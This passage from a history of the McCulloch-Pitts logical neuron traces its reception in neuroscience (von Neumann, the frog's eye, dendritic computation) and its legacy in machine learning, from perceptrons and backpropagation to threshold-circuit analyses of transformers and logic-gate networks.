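The link to symbolic AI is even less direct. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw's Logic Theorist of 1956, usually considered the first symbolic AI program, searched for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*. It used the same logic as McCulloch and Pitts, but no neurons. They influenced it largely through the computer it ran on, since von Neumann had used their neurons to describe the EDVAC.

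By the mid-1950s, researchers were also using those computers, with their electronic switching circuits, to find out what model neurons could learn. Farley and Clark, Rochester's group and Rosenblatt all tested their ideas by simulation, because hand calculation was impractical for a network whose weights changed at every step.

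## The logical neuron as a theory of the brain, 1943–2026

McCulloch and Pitts meant their networks as a theory of the mind, although the networks also helped people to design computers and, later, learning machines. In the closing section of their 1943 paper, they identified the smallest possible mental event, which McCulloch called a psychon, with the firing of a single neuron. They took each firing to stand for the proposition that the neuron's proper stimulus had just occurred, so every mental event was about something. Because neurons combine these propositions with AND, OR and NOT, "the fundamental relations are those of two-valued logic" in every school of psychology. McCulloch and Pitts concluded that specifying the network would contribute everything that psychology could achieve.

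McCulloch and Pitts also drew conclusions about knowledge. The present state of a network seldom reveals its past, and they thought this fitted the way eyewitnesses contradict one another. If the network changes, its states no longer refer to the same facts, which may lead to hallucinations, delusions or ringing in the ears. Sherrington had complained in 1940 that mind "goes more ghostly than a ghost" in the physical world, and McCulloch and Pitts replied that this was no longer true in their networks.

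In May 1943 McCulloch told a meeting of psychiatrists that a theory connecting mind and body had to account for both purposes and ideas. As Piccinini recounts, he credited Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow with explaining purpose as feedback, and said his own work with Pitts would account for ideas.

McCulloch went on to apply networks to choice and to illness. Kay describes a 1945 network that chose A over B, B over C, and C over A. In *Machines That Think and Want*, McCulloch recalled people who had ranked three similar rectangles in this circular way. He had thrown the data out as inconsistent, but he now took such results as evidence that the brain has no single scale of value. In 1948 he explained causalgia, a persistent burning pain, as a reflex loop that had gone wrong, and offered it as a model for neurosis.

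### What an impulse is about

Piccinini objects that McCulloch inferred the mental character of nervous activity directly from its logical form. If a neuron fires one step after X and Y have both fired, the formula "X AND Y" correctly describes when it fires. But this doesn't show that anybody is thinking "X and Y", since the same formulas describe Shannon's relays, which nobody supposes have ideas.

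Shannon's work also shows that a circuit's physical behaviour does not determine which logical operation it performs. He wrote 0 for a closed circuit and later engineers wrote 1, so the same two contacts in series went from representing OR to representing AND. Similarly, McCulloch and Pitts's AND neuron becomes an OR neuron if silence counts as "true" and firing as "false".

McCulloch's partial answer was that an impulse is about its cause, because a neuron fires only if something has made it fire. He considered an impulse false if its cause was unnatural, as when pressing on an eyeball makes people see light. But pressure sets off the same cells as light does. If an impulse means whatever can cause it, it means "light or pressure" and is true in both cases. To call the pressure case a mistake, McCulloch needed a reason why light is the proper cause, and neither the wiring nor the logic provides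 one. Philosophers such as Ruth Millikan later looked for the reason in evolution. On their account, the cells exist because responding to light helped the animal's ancestors survive. Piccinini notes that McCulloch never stated the problem explicitly, and that writers on computational theories of mind began to discuss it only in the late 1960s.

McCulloch and Pitts intended two-valued logic as a description of real brains. Their warning that formal equivalence was not a factual explanation applied only to their replacement of a network that learns with a fixed one. They were cautious about the mechanism of learning, but they wrote that the real changes behind it "in no way affect the conclusions" of the theory. They also described the mental aspects of behaviour as "rigorously deducible from present neurophysiology".

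### Recognising a shape by averaging

A person can recognise a square wherever it appears and whatever its size. In *How We Know Universals* (1947), Pitts and McCulloch looked for networks that could do the same.

They treated a sensory area of the brain as a sheet of neurons. Let φ be the pattern of activity on it, with the value 1 at each point where a neuron has just fired and 0 elsewhere. Let G be a group of N transformations, such as shifts or enlargements, that leave the figure the same. "Group" means that any two of them in succession amount to another member, and that each can be undone. Finally, let f be any rule that assigns a number to a pattern. Pitts and McCulloch applied every transformation T to the pattern, calculated f each time, and took the average:

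a = (1/N) Σ f(Tφ), summed over every T in G

The result is the same for every version of the figure. If the pattern has already undergone a transformation S, the sum contains the terms f(TSφ). As T runs through the whole group, so does TS, so these are the same terms in a different order.

Chords provide a small example. Number the twelve notes of an octave from 0 to 11, and treat notes an octave apart as the same, so that a shift past 11 starts again at 0. Let f be the output of an AND neuron that fires only if notes 0, 4 and 7 are all present. There are twelve possible shifts:

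| Chord | Notes | Shifts that make the neuron fire | Average, a |
|---|---|---|---|
| C major | 0, 4, 7 | 1 | 1/12 |
| D major | 2, 6, 9 | 1 | 1/12 |
| C minor | 0, 3, 7 | 0 | 0 |

The average distinguishes major from minor chords regardless of pitch, but a single average can't identify every chord. Adding note 10 to C major leaves the average at 1/12, so the network needs a second neuron that also requires note 10. Pitts and McCulloch therefore used a set of averages, each with its own f.

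A network could make all the transformed copies at once and examine each with its own neurons, but this would take an implausible number of neurons. Pitts and McCulloch proposed using the same neurons to examine the copies in turn, which takes fewer neurons but more time. For hearing, they placed the mechanism in Heschl's gyrus, a strip of cortex two or three centimetres long on which pitches lie in order, with equal distances between octaves. The incoming fibres slant upwards, so each higher level of cells receives the pattern a little further along the strip. Only one level at a time gets the extra excitation it needs to fire. The alpha rhythm, an electrical wave of about ten cycles a second, carries this excitation up and down through the levels. The cells below therefore receive the chord as if it were sliding up and down in pitch, and they add up the results over each sweep. In the visual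 cortex, the levels would correspond to different sizes.

The final pattern need not look like the figure. If the receiving cells responded only to corners, a square that grew and shrank would trace four spokes on them. Pitts and McCulloch made this point against the Gestalt psychologists, who expected a picture of the figure in the brain, and against neurologists who expected a special cell for squares.

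The scanning mechanism had a serious difficulty from the start. Adrian and Bryan Matthews had shown in 1934 that the alpha rhythm largely disappears when people open their eyes and look at something, which is when they would need it to recognise shapes. McCulloch later cited an experiment in which a grid of cuts 2 millimetres apart, through the full depth of the cortex, caused no loss of bodily sensation. This result fits a theory in which the important connections run vertically, but it also fits many other theories.

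Their proposal for position did better. The superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, would calculate the centre of brightness of the visual field and turn the eyes towards it. As the centre approached the point of gaze, the signal to turn the eyes would shrink to zero and they would stop. Every square would end up in the middle of the visual field, wherever it first appeared. The physiologist Julia Apter had already shown in cats that each point of the colliculus receives signals from one part of the visual field and can turn the gaze towards that part.

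Pitts and McCulloch saw that an experimenter could test the details by exciting two points at once. Suppose one point alone turns the eyes 10 degrees and the other turns them 20 degrees in the same direction. If the colliculus simply adds up its signals, the eyes should turn 30 degrees. If it divides by the total brightness, they should turn between 10 and 20 degrees. David Robinson stimulated two points at once in monkeys in 1972 and found that the eyes turned by a weighted average of the two angles. The successful part of the 1947 paper used sums and feedback, with hardly any propositional logic.

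### Von Neumann's doubts

Von Neumann used McCulloch and Pitts's neurons to design a computer in 1945. In November 1946 he wrote to Wiener that, once people had absorbed the achievements of Turing, Pitts and McCulloch, the situation was "rather worse than better than before". They had shown that a suitable network could do anything one could specify exactly, so a model that reproduced a behaviour was no evidence that the brain produced it the same way. Only microscopic work on the cells could reveal the actual mechanism.

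He thought the methods of neurology far too coarse for this, and compared them to investigating the ENIAC by spraying it with a fire hose or dropping cobblestones into its circuits. He suggested starting with something much simpler than a brain, such as a virus. McCulloch and Pitts had acknowledged in 1943 that many networks could produce the same behaviour, but had presented this mainly as a difficulty for psychiatrists.

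Von Neumann made his doubts public in September 1948 at Caltech's *Hixon Symposium on Cerebral Mechanisms in Behavior*, which brought him and McCulloch together with Lorente de Nó, the psychologist Karl Lashley and others who studied the brain. According to Kay, he asked his audience to accept the idea of living organisms as purely digital machines, and admitted that it was an oversimplification. He then said that the 1943 result had settled one old argument. A network could perform any function that anyone could describe completely and unambiguously in words, so nobody could claim that such a function was beyond a mechanism.

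He doubted whether such descriptions exist for the functions that matter. It is easy to define a triangle, but much harder to list everything that people recognise as one, including badly drawn and partly hidden triangles. The shortest complete description of how people see might be a wiring diagram of the visual brain, in which case translating the network into logic would not simplify anything. According to Lettvin's summary of the lecture, logic might have to become like neurology much more than neurology would have to become like logic.

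McCulloch's own talk, "Why the Mind Is in the Head", departed somewhat from the fixed networks of 1943. He argued, as Pitts would in 1955, that people inherit only the general scheme of their connections, and that chance and experience determine the rest. The mind is in the head, he said, because only there are so many connections possible. He calculated that a comparable machine built from vacuum tubes would need Niagara Falls to power it and the Niagara River to cool it.

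Lashley raised another difficulty, arguing that a stimulus always reaches a brain that is already active and organised. The networks in McCulloch and Pitts's first three theorems, however, stay silent until an input arrives.

### Voltages inside the cell

In 1951 John Eccles and his colleagues in New Zealand pushed fine glass electrodes into motor nerve cells in the spinal cords of cats. Excitatory impulses raised the voltage inside the cell, and raised it further when more synapses were active. If the voltage reached the threshold, the cell fired. Inhibitory impulses lowered the voltage. This drop contradicted Eccles's own electrical theory of inhibition, and he accepted that nerve endings act on these cells by releasing a chemical.

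McCulloch and Pitts had considered two explanations of inhibition in 1943. An inhibitory synapse might release a substance that raised the threshold, or it might be placed so that its electrical effect opposed excitation. They ruled out the substance "unless and until it be substantiated". Their choice did little harm to the theory, since the theorem on relative inhibition holds whatever causes the inhibition.

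The graded voltages were a bigger problem. They last for several milliseconds, so impulses that arrive at different times can add up within one cell. McCulloch and Pitts had attributed such effects to chains of cells, but a single cell combines quantities that vary continuously in size and time.

In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the nerve impulse with differential equations, based on their measurements of the squid's giant nerve fibre. In their theory, the all-or-none impulse results from smooth changes in how easily sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane. The all-or-none law remained a good description of the impulse in a long fibre, but it was no longer a natural starting point for a theory of the whole cell.

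### The frog's eye

McCulloch and Pitts worked with Lettvin and Maturana on the next important study, *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), recording impulses from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve. A frog hunts by sight, but its eyes do not follow moving prey. They move only to keep the image steady when the frog itself moves, as on a rocking lily pad.

Lettvin and colleagues first searched for the stimulus that made a fibre fire most. They then varied everything else about the stimulus to find out which feature mattered. To do this, they used magnets to move small objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog. Lettvin and colleagues found four types of fibre:

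| Type | What makes it fire |
|---|---|
| Sustained contrast | a sharp edge that moves into view and stays there |
| Net convexity | a small, dark, rounded object that moves into view |
| Moving edge | an edge, but only while it moves |
| Net dimming | a fall in brightness over a wide area |

The convexity fibres attracted the most attention because they respond to objects the size of a fly. In one test, a convexity fibre did not fire when the group moved a colour photograph of the frog's natural habitat in front of the eye. It fired vigorously when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but did not fire when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

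Each fibre receives signals from many light-sensitive cells and conveys a pattern in the light rather than its strength at one point. The eye therefore sends the brain information "in a language already highly organized and interpreted". This supported McCulloch in one respect, because an impulse in a convexity fibre can naturally be translated as a proposition, such as "a small dark thing is moving here". Kay reports that McCulloch considered the work a major step towards an experimental theory of knowledge.

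It gave much less support to the idea that networks of all-or-none neurons produce such propositions. The processing takes place in the retina, and later recordings showed that most retinal cells between the light-sensitive cells and the optic nerve signal with graded voltages instead of impulses.

### The break with Wiener and Pitts's later years

Pitts had turned away from logic long before the frog experiments. According to Lettvin, between 1944 and 1951 he worked on large networks with random connections in two and three dimensions. In 1951 he proposed an experiment to measure how richly the cells in a piece of living cortex were connected. The experimenter would cut the piece free from its surroundings but leave its blood supply intact, stimulate one edge through many electrodes, and record from the opposite edge.

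McCulloch gave up his professorship in Illinois that year for a research post at MIT, largely to work with Wiener. Lettvin and the physiologist Patrick Wall came with him. In 1952, by Lettvin's account, Wiener broke off all relations with the group. He sent a telegram to Jerome Wiesner, who had brought them to MIT, permanently ending his connection with their projects. Lettvin blamed a personal misunderstanding that Wiener's family had exploited, but declined to describe it. A biography published half a century later gives a more detailed story, in which Wiener's wife invented an accusation about their daughter and members of the group.

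Pitts kept working for a time after his break with Wiener. He designed a study that used recordings at many points to locate electric currents inside the spinal cord. The group spent almost a year doing the calculations by hand and published the study in 1955. He then studied smell, but lost interest after two or three years. Lettvin wrote that Pitts had declined steadily since the break, destroyed everything he had done under Wiener, and wrote almost nothing after about 1958.

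Pitts had been working on random networks since the 1940s and had defended them in public in 1955, which counts against the popular story that the frog's eye destroyed his belief in a logical brain. The evidence for that story is a remark by Lettvin that the result had disappointed Pitts, although Pitts would never admit it. Pitts had also told McCulloch in a letter, probably written before the break, that he had been growing apathetic and depressed for two or three years. The break may have made his depression much worse, but is unlikely to have been its only cause.

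Pitts and McCulloch remained friends. Piccinini reports that on 21 April 1969 Pitts wrote to McCulloch from a hospital bed, discussing both men's illnesses and hoping they could meet and talk about philosophy again. Pitts died that May and McCulloch in September.

### Why physiologists paid little attention

Lettvin blamed the attitudes of physiologists, who collected measurements, distrusted speculation, and avoided any mention of the mind until they retired. He recalled that even the frog results were hard to present as findings because colleagues took them for speculation.

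Lettvin also thought the theory had exposed a weakness in physiologists' methods. He doubted that anyone using those methods on a computer, by tracing its wires, stimulating whole circuit boards, pulling boards out, and recording from single components, would ever learn what it was calculating. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried something similar on a simulated microprocessor running three video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found that some were needed to start only one of the games. A physiologist might have called these the transistors for that game, but they performed simple operations with no special connection to it.

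Piccinini's simpler explanation for the neglect is that the theory made no predictions physiologists could test and explained none of their observations. McCulloch and Pitts did not use it directly in their later experiments either. This explanation is more convincing than prejudice alone, since physiologists readily accepted Hodgkin and Huxley's equations, which were also highly mathematical but predicted the shape and speed of the nerve impulse. Most theorists of the nervous system went back to differential equations, which Rashevsky's group had used, and added methods from statistics and control theory.

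The best defence of the theory is that McCulloch and Pitts described a possible brain. McCulloch said they had deliberately made their neurons "as impoverished as possible", and Kay compares them to the frictionless surfaces of Newtonian physics. Lettvin saw their achievement as proving that parts much like nerve cells could perform tasks that people class as mental. The proof holds whether or not any animal has such a network, and it is a reply to anyone who thinks a mechanism could not reason.

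However, the comparison with physics has a limit. An engineer can start with a frictionless surface and add friction to get a better prediction, but the formula for a logical neuron has no place for graded voltages or irregular timing. McCulloch and Pitts also concluded in 1943 that thought in real brains consists of logical operations, which does not follow from a proof that logical networks could produce thought.

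### How much one nerve cell can compute

The dendrites, which McCulloch and Pitts had left out of their model, can do some of a cell's computing themselves.

Albert Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded from dendrites in slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They found electrical spikes, carried by calcium, that were largest when the stimulus was just strong enough to trigger them and smaller when it was stronger. Such a dendrite can compute exclusive-or. When each of two inputs is just strong enough to trigger a spike, either one alone produces a large spike, but both together produce a weak one. McCulloch and Pitts needed three neurons for the same function. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated exclusive-or in a computer model based on their recordings, so it remains to be shown that living brains use dendrites this way.

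David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London (2021) asked how large an artificial network has to be to imitate one cortical cell. They simulated a rat cell in detail, with thousands of synapses, and trained networks to predict its output to the millisecond. A good match required five to eight layers. NMDA receptors let nearby synapses on a branch strengthen one another's effects. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulated synapses, one hidden layer was enough. The number of layers depends on the precision required and on the kind of network, so it is not a direct count of the logical steps inside a cell.

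The threshold unit may still be a fair description of part of a cell. In 2003 Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel found that a two-layer network could predict the average firing rate of a detailed model cell. Each thin branch acted as one unit of the first layer, and the cell body combined the branches' outputs.

Branches also differ in how they learn. William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama (2025) watched individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a task. On the dendrites near the base of the cell, synapses grew stronger if they were active when the cell fired, much as Hebb had proposed. On the dendrites that reach towards the surface of the brain, synapses grew stronger if they were active together with their neighbours, whether or not the cell fired. A single cell therefore follows at least two learning rules.

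For some questions, the wiring matters more than these details. Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024) built a computer model of the fruit fly's brain, with more than 125,000 cells, from a map of its connections. The model cells all worked the same simple way, adding up excitation and inhibition, letting the total leak away over time, and firing at a fixed threshold. When Shiu and colleagues activated the cells that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted many of the cells that respond to sugar and that flies need to start feeding. This is the best recent support for McCulloch's view that the power of a nervous system lies in its circuits. But the model cells add up continuous quantities, and the predictions concern feeding and grooming, not reasoning. The model also starts with every cell silent, as McCulloch and Pitts's loop-free networks did, so it is poorly suited to circuits that work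 by reducing ongoing activity.

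## Threshold units in machine learning, 1969–2026

The all-or-none unit was a doubtful model of a nerve cell because nerve cells also have graded voltages, but machine learning researchers kept using it until the 1980s. Their main difficulty was training more than one layer of these units.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert asked what Rosenblatt's machines could compute with the best possible weights. Only the response unit's weights could change, so what a machine could compute depended heavily on how many points of the retina each association unit was connected to. They defined the order of a task as the smallest number *k* for which a machine can perform the task using association units connected to at most *k* points each.

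OR has order 1, because the response unit can compute it from association units that each take input from a single point. Exclusive-or has order 2. Its extension to *n* points is parity, for which the response unit must fire when an odd number of points are on. Minsky and Papert proved that parity has order *n*, so at least one association unit must take input from the whole retina.

Their proof averages over transformations, as Pitts and McCulloch had done in 1947. Suppose a perceptron can compute parity with association units that each depend on *k* points or fewer. Shuffling the points does not change how many are on, so averaging the weights over every shuffle gives a perceptron that still computes parity. The response unit's sum now depends only on *m*, the number of points that are on, and is a polynomial in *m* of degree at most *k*. For parity, the sum must be below the threshold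 when *m* = 0, reach it when *m* = 1, fall below it again when *m* = 2, and so on up to *m* = *n*, the total number of points. A polynomial needs a degree of at least *n* to alternate in this way, so *k* must be at least *n*.

Minsky and Papert also showed that the order needed to judge whether a figure is in one piece grows without limit as the retina gets larger.

The theorems in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) covered machines with one layer of changeable weights and restricted association units. Minsky and Papert knew that layered networks could compute exclusive-or, although people often remember the book as a proof that neural networks cannot. Their view that extending the work to networks with several trainable layers would prove sterile was only an intuitive judgement.

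### Why a step blocks training

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a network with many weights. It works out how the error *E* changes as each weight *w* changes, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

change in *w* = −*r* × (slope of *E* with respect to *w*)

A threshold unit gives this method no useful slope. Suppose the weighted sum is 0.4 and the threshold is 1. Raising the weight of an active input by 0.01 raises the sum to 0.41, but the unit's output stays at 0 and the error doesn't change. The slope is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where the output jumps and the slope is undefined.

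The perceptron rule does not need a slope, because the trainer knows what the response unit should have done. Widrow and Hoff measured the error before the sum reached the step. Neither method works for a hidden unit, which lies between the inputs and the output, because nobody knows what it should output.

The remedy was to replace the step with a smooth curve, usually the logistic function

y = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

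where *s* is the weighted sum minus the threshold. The output is close to 0 when *s* is very negative and close to 1 when it is large, so from a distance the curve looks like a step. Its slope is y(1 − y), which is never exactly 0.

Backpropagation uses these slopes to find each hidden unit's share of the error. Suppose a hidden unit has an output of 0.5 and connects to the output unit with a weight of 2. The output unit gives 0.6 when the right answer is 1. If the error is half the squared difference, it changes with each unit's sum at these rates:

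- Output unit: (0.6 − 1) × 0.6 × 0.4 = −0.096
- Hidden unit: −0.096 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.048

Both rates are negative, so raising either sum reduces the error. A weight that brings an input of 1 to the hidden unit therefore increases by 0.048*r*. If either unit used a step function, the second product would contain a factor of 0, and the weight would never change. In a deeper network, the same calculation continues backwards one layer at a time.

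Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method of calculating slopes backwards in 1970, and Paul Werbos proposed it for networks. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. In one of their examples, parity, the network had as many hidden units as inputs. After training, the hidden units counted how many inputs were on, with the first coming on if at least one input was on, the second if at least two were, and so on.

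Backpropagation has no counterpart to the perceptron's convergence theorem, and it can stop at a poor solution. The logistic curve also causes trouble in deep networks, because its slope is never more than 1/4. Ignoring the effect of the weights, ten layers multiply the error signal by at most about one millionth. Many later networks therefore use a unit whose output is 0 below its threshold and rises in a straight line above it, with a slope of 1. The fibres in Pitts's 1942 networks responded in the same way, except that their response had an upper limit. This unit, now common in machine learning, is therefore more like the fibres Pitts modelled in Rashevsky's tradition than the neuron he described with McCulloch a year later.

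### Counting with threshold units

The network that learned parity also shows how much threshold units gain by counting. Let T₁ fire if at least one of *n* inputs is on, T₂ if at least two are, and so on up to Tₙ. An output unit adds them with alternating signs:

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 if three inputs are on, and 0 if four are on. An output unit with a threshold of 1 therefore computes parity, and the network needs only *n* + 1 units. Von Neumann had separated the cases in his adder in the same way. For 20 inputs, counting needs 21 units, while McCulloch and Pitts's method of building one detector for each row of the truth table with output 1 would need 524,288 detectors and an OR neuron.

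Computer scientists measure a circuit by its size, the number of gates, and its depth, the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth matters because gates at the same level can work at the same time. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines the class TC⁰ as the Boolean functions that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute. Each input length *n* has its own circuit. The depth must stay the same as *n* grows, and the number of gates must stay below some fixed power of *n*, such as n³. A simple procedure must also be able to generate all the circuits, so that answers can't be built into them in advance.

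A majority gate, which fires if at least half of its inputs are on, can test for any other number if a designer adds constant inputs. To test whether at least two of five inputs are on, for example, the designer adds a sixth that is always on. The gate then fires when at least three of the six are on, which means at least two of the original five.

Shallow circuits can compute more if their gates can count. In the early 1980s Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser, and independently Miklós Ajtai, proved that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates cannot compute parity with constant depth and polynomial size, even if the AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.

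### Transformers as threshold circuits

A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token, or piece of text. In every layer, an operation called attention gives each token a weighted average of the numbers for other tokens, and a small network then processes the result. The number of layers stays the same however long the text is.

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can simulate a single pass of a transformer. They assumed that each number in the transformer has *c* log *n* bits of precision, where *c* is a constant and *n* is the length of the input. This is enough to record a position in the text. For example, ten bits can distinguish about a thousand positions.

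Most of the proof uses truth tables. A function of *c* log *n* bits has a table with n^c rows, a polynomial number, so an OR of ANDs can compute it with polynomial size and depth 3. This covers every operation on a few numbers, however complicated. Attention also has to add *n* numbers, which together have too many bits for a table of this size, so the circuit needs threshold gates. Merrill, Sabharwal and Noah Smith had already shown in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) that such gates can add *n* numbers in constant depth. If an addition takes depth *a*, a transformer with *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)d, whatever the length of the text.

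Merrill and Sabharwal proved a logical version of this result in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022). They showed that each transformer of this kind can be expressed as a formula with the ordinary quantifiers "for all" and "there exists" and one more, meaning "for at least half of the positions". McCulloch and Pitts's Theorem I had likewise given a formula for every neuron in a network without loops. For a real language model, such a formula would be far too long for anyone to learn much from reading it.

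In the other direction, *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that transformers of this precision can compute everything in TC⁰ if they have extra blank tokens as working space. The extra tokens represent a circuit's gates and their connections. Attention averages each gate's inputs, and the model compares the average with the gate's threshold. These transformers and networks of threshold units can therefore imitate each other.

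### Why writing out steps adds power

A single pass probably cannot solve the following shuffling game. Five numbered cups stand in a row, someone swaps pairs of them many times, and the task is to give the final order. A finite automaton can do this for any number of swaps, because there are only 120 possible orders and it only has to update the order after each swap. By Kleene's theorem, a network of McCulloch–Pitts neurons with loops can do it too.

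A circuit of constant depth must process all the swaps in a fixed number of stages. David Barrington showed in the 1980s that tasks of this kind are among the hardest in NC¹, the class of functions that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute when each gate has a limited number of inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of *n*. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls it a "widely believed conjecture" that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. If they do, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow arbitrarily long shuffles in one pass.

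The task becomes easy if the model writes out the order after each swap, a method researchers call chain of thought. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so each pass only has to apply one swap to the last order written down. The number of sequential steps can then grow with the length of the output.

How much a transformer gains from writing out steps depends on how many it may write. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time. Another proof uses a two-layer transformer that writes out the values of a circuit's gates one after another, however deep the circuit is. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) states that with no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate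 any Turing machine by keeping track of its state and tape in the tokens they generate. McCulloch and Pitts made the same distinction in 1943 between a network and a network with a tape.

A model can also gain steps without writing words. A looped transformer does this by passing its numbers through the same layers repeatedly. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such a model can match any deterministic chain-of-thought computation, using one loop for each step.

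All these theorems concern what some choice of weights could compute. Training may not find those weights, so a model may fail at a task well within TC⁰. The theorems also require the precision to grow slowly with the length of the text. Kleene's limit on finite networks applies when the precision and maximum length are fixed.

### Circuit problems solved in 2026

Nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, although AI systems solved several related problems in the autumn of 2026. Such proofs are hard because they have to rule out every small circuit. Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all Boolean functions of *n* variables need roughly 2ⁿ/n contacts, because there are far more functions than small circuits. But this counting argument does not show that any particular function needs that many.

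The best lower bound on the number of gates needed to decide whether a list contains a duplicate had grown only in proportion to the list's length. WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag uit de jaren* (2026) reports that in November an OpenAI model produced a proof about matrix multiplication, and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that an intermediate step implied that the number of gates must grow faster than the list. Daniel Weis wrote out the argument the same day and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilds OpenAI's Lean proof and proves that any circuit of two-input gates can be translated into the kind of network that proof covers. The improvement is very small, and TC⁰ allows any polynomial number of gates, so the result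 does not separate the two classes.

Anthropic released another computer-checked proof that month, on circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. It shows that such circuits need more than any polynomial number of operations to compute the permanent, a sum of products over all the ways of choosing one entry from each row and column of a matrix. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that the result does not carry over to Boolean circuits, which may be much more powerful. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists theoretical problems from OpenAI's October release, and it has no entry on TC⁰ and NC¹ either.

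The much larger question of whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December. Fortnow pointed out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof that P and NP differ would have to show that every possible set of weights in a neural network fails on some hard problem, such as finding a large group of mutual friends in a social network.

### Training networks of two-valued parts

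Smooth units made training possible, but they require a lot of arithmetic with fractional numbers. Some engineers therefore train a network with smooth quantities and then run it with two-valued ones.

In a binary network, every weight and every signal is +1 or −1. The product of a weight and a signal is +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ, which is the same rule as for Shannon's staircase lamp. A unit with a threshold of 0 fires if at least half of its inputs agree with their weights. A chip can compute this without multiplication, using only simple gates and a counter.

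To train such a network, the program stores a real number for each weight and uses only the number's sign when it calculates the output. When it calculates the slopes, it treats the step as a straight line with a slope of 1, a method engineers call the straight-through estimator. This slope is strictly wrong, but it usually points in a useful direction. The stored numbers let small corrections accumulate until a weight changes. For example, if the stored number is 0.03, the weight is +1. After three corrections of −0.02, the number is −0.03 and the weight is −1.

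Logic-gate networks do without weights altogether once training is over. Each gate has two inputs and learns which of the 16 Boolean functions to compute. Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced a way of training them in 2022. They let signals take any value from 0 to 1 and replaced the logical operations with arithmetic:

| Operation | Arithmetic | Result for a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| a AND b | ab | 0.72 |
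| a OR b | a + b − ab | 0.98 |
| a exclusive-or b | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 |

Aiken's laboratory had used the same formula for OR in 1951. If *a* and *b* are the probabilities of two independent events, the results are exact probabilities, so the method is also related to the one that Landahl, McCulloch and Pitts published in 1943.

During training, each gate computes a mixture of all 16 functions. For example, if a gate is half AND and half OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0, AND gives 0 and OR gives 1, so the gate outputs 0.5. If a higher output would reduce the error, gradient descent increases the share of OR. After training, the designer keeps only the function with the largest share in each gate. The result is an ordinary switching circuit, which engineers can simplify with Boolean algebra.

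This last step can reduce accuracy, because a gate that was 60 per cent OR becomes entirely OR. *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) is one of several recent papers on the problem. Another difficulty is choosing the connections, which the first networks of this kind fixed at random. *LILogic Net* (2025) describes a network that learns its connections along with its gates.

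### Accuracy, speed and energy

MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, is the usual first test. *LILogic Net* lists results for Petersen and colleagues' original design, DiffLogicNet, and for LogicTreeNet, a later one that applies the same small trees of gates all over the image. The speeds are for an FPGA, a chip whose gates and wiring engineers can set after manufacture:

| Network | Gates | Accuracy | Images per second |
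|---|---|---|---|
| DiffLogicNet, small | 48,000 | 97.69% | – |
| DiffLogicNet | 384,000 | 98.47% | – |
| LogicTreeNet, small | 147,000 | 98.46% | 250 million |
| LogicTreeNet, medium | 566,000 | 99.23% | 200 million |
| LogicTreeNet, large | 1,270,000 | 99.35% | – |

The small LogicTreeNet is as accurate as the full DiffLogicNet with well under half the gates. Using nearly four times as many gates halves its errors, but doubling the gate count again removes only about a sixth of the remaining errors.

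*Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes a chip designed to run one trained MNIST network, using an old 130-nanometre manufacturing process. A signal passes through the circuit in at most 23.9 nanoseconds, so the chip could process 41.8 million images a second, using 2.0 nanojoules for each. The estimates for a 16-nanometre process are 4.2 nanoseconds and 0.069 nanojoules. These figures come from an analysis of the finished layout, and nobody had measured them on a manufactured chip.

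MNIST is an easy test, and logic-gate networks do less well on harder ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) reports 86.3 per cent accuracy for an earlier logic-gate network that used 29 times fewer logic operations than its predecessors. Conventional networks have exceeded 99 per cent. Logic-gate networks are therefore most promising for small, fixed tasks where speed or power consumption matters more than achieving the highest accuracy.

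### Recent credit for the 1943 paper

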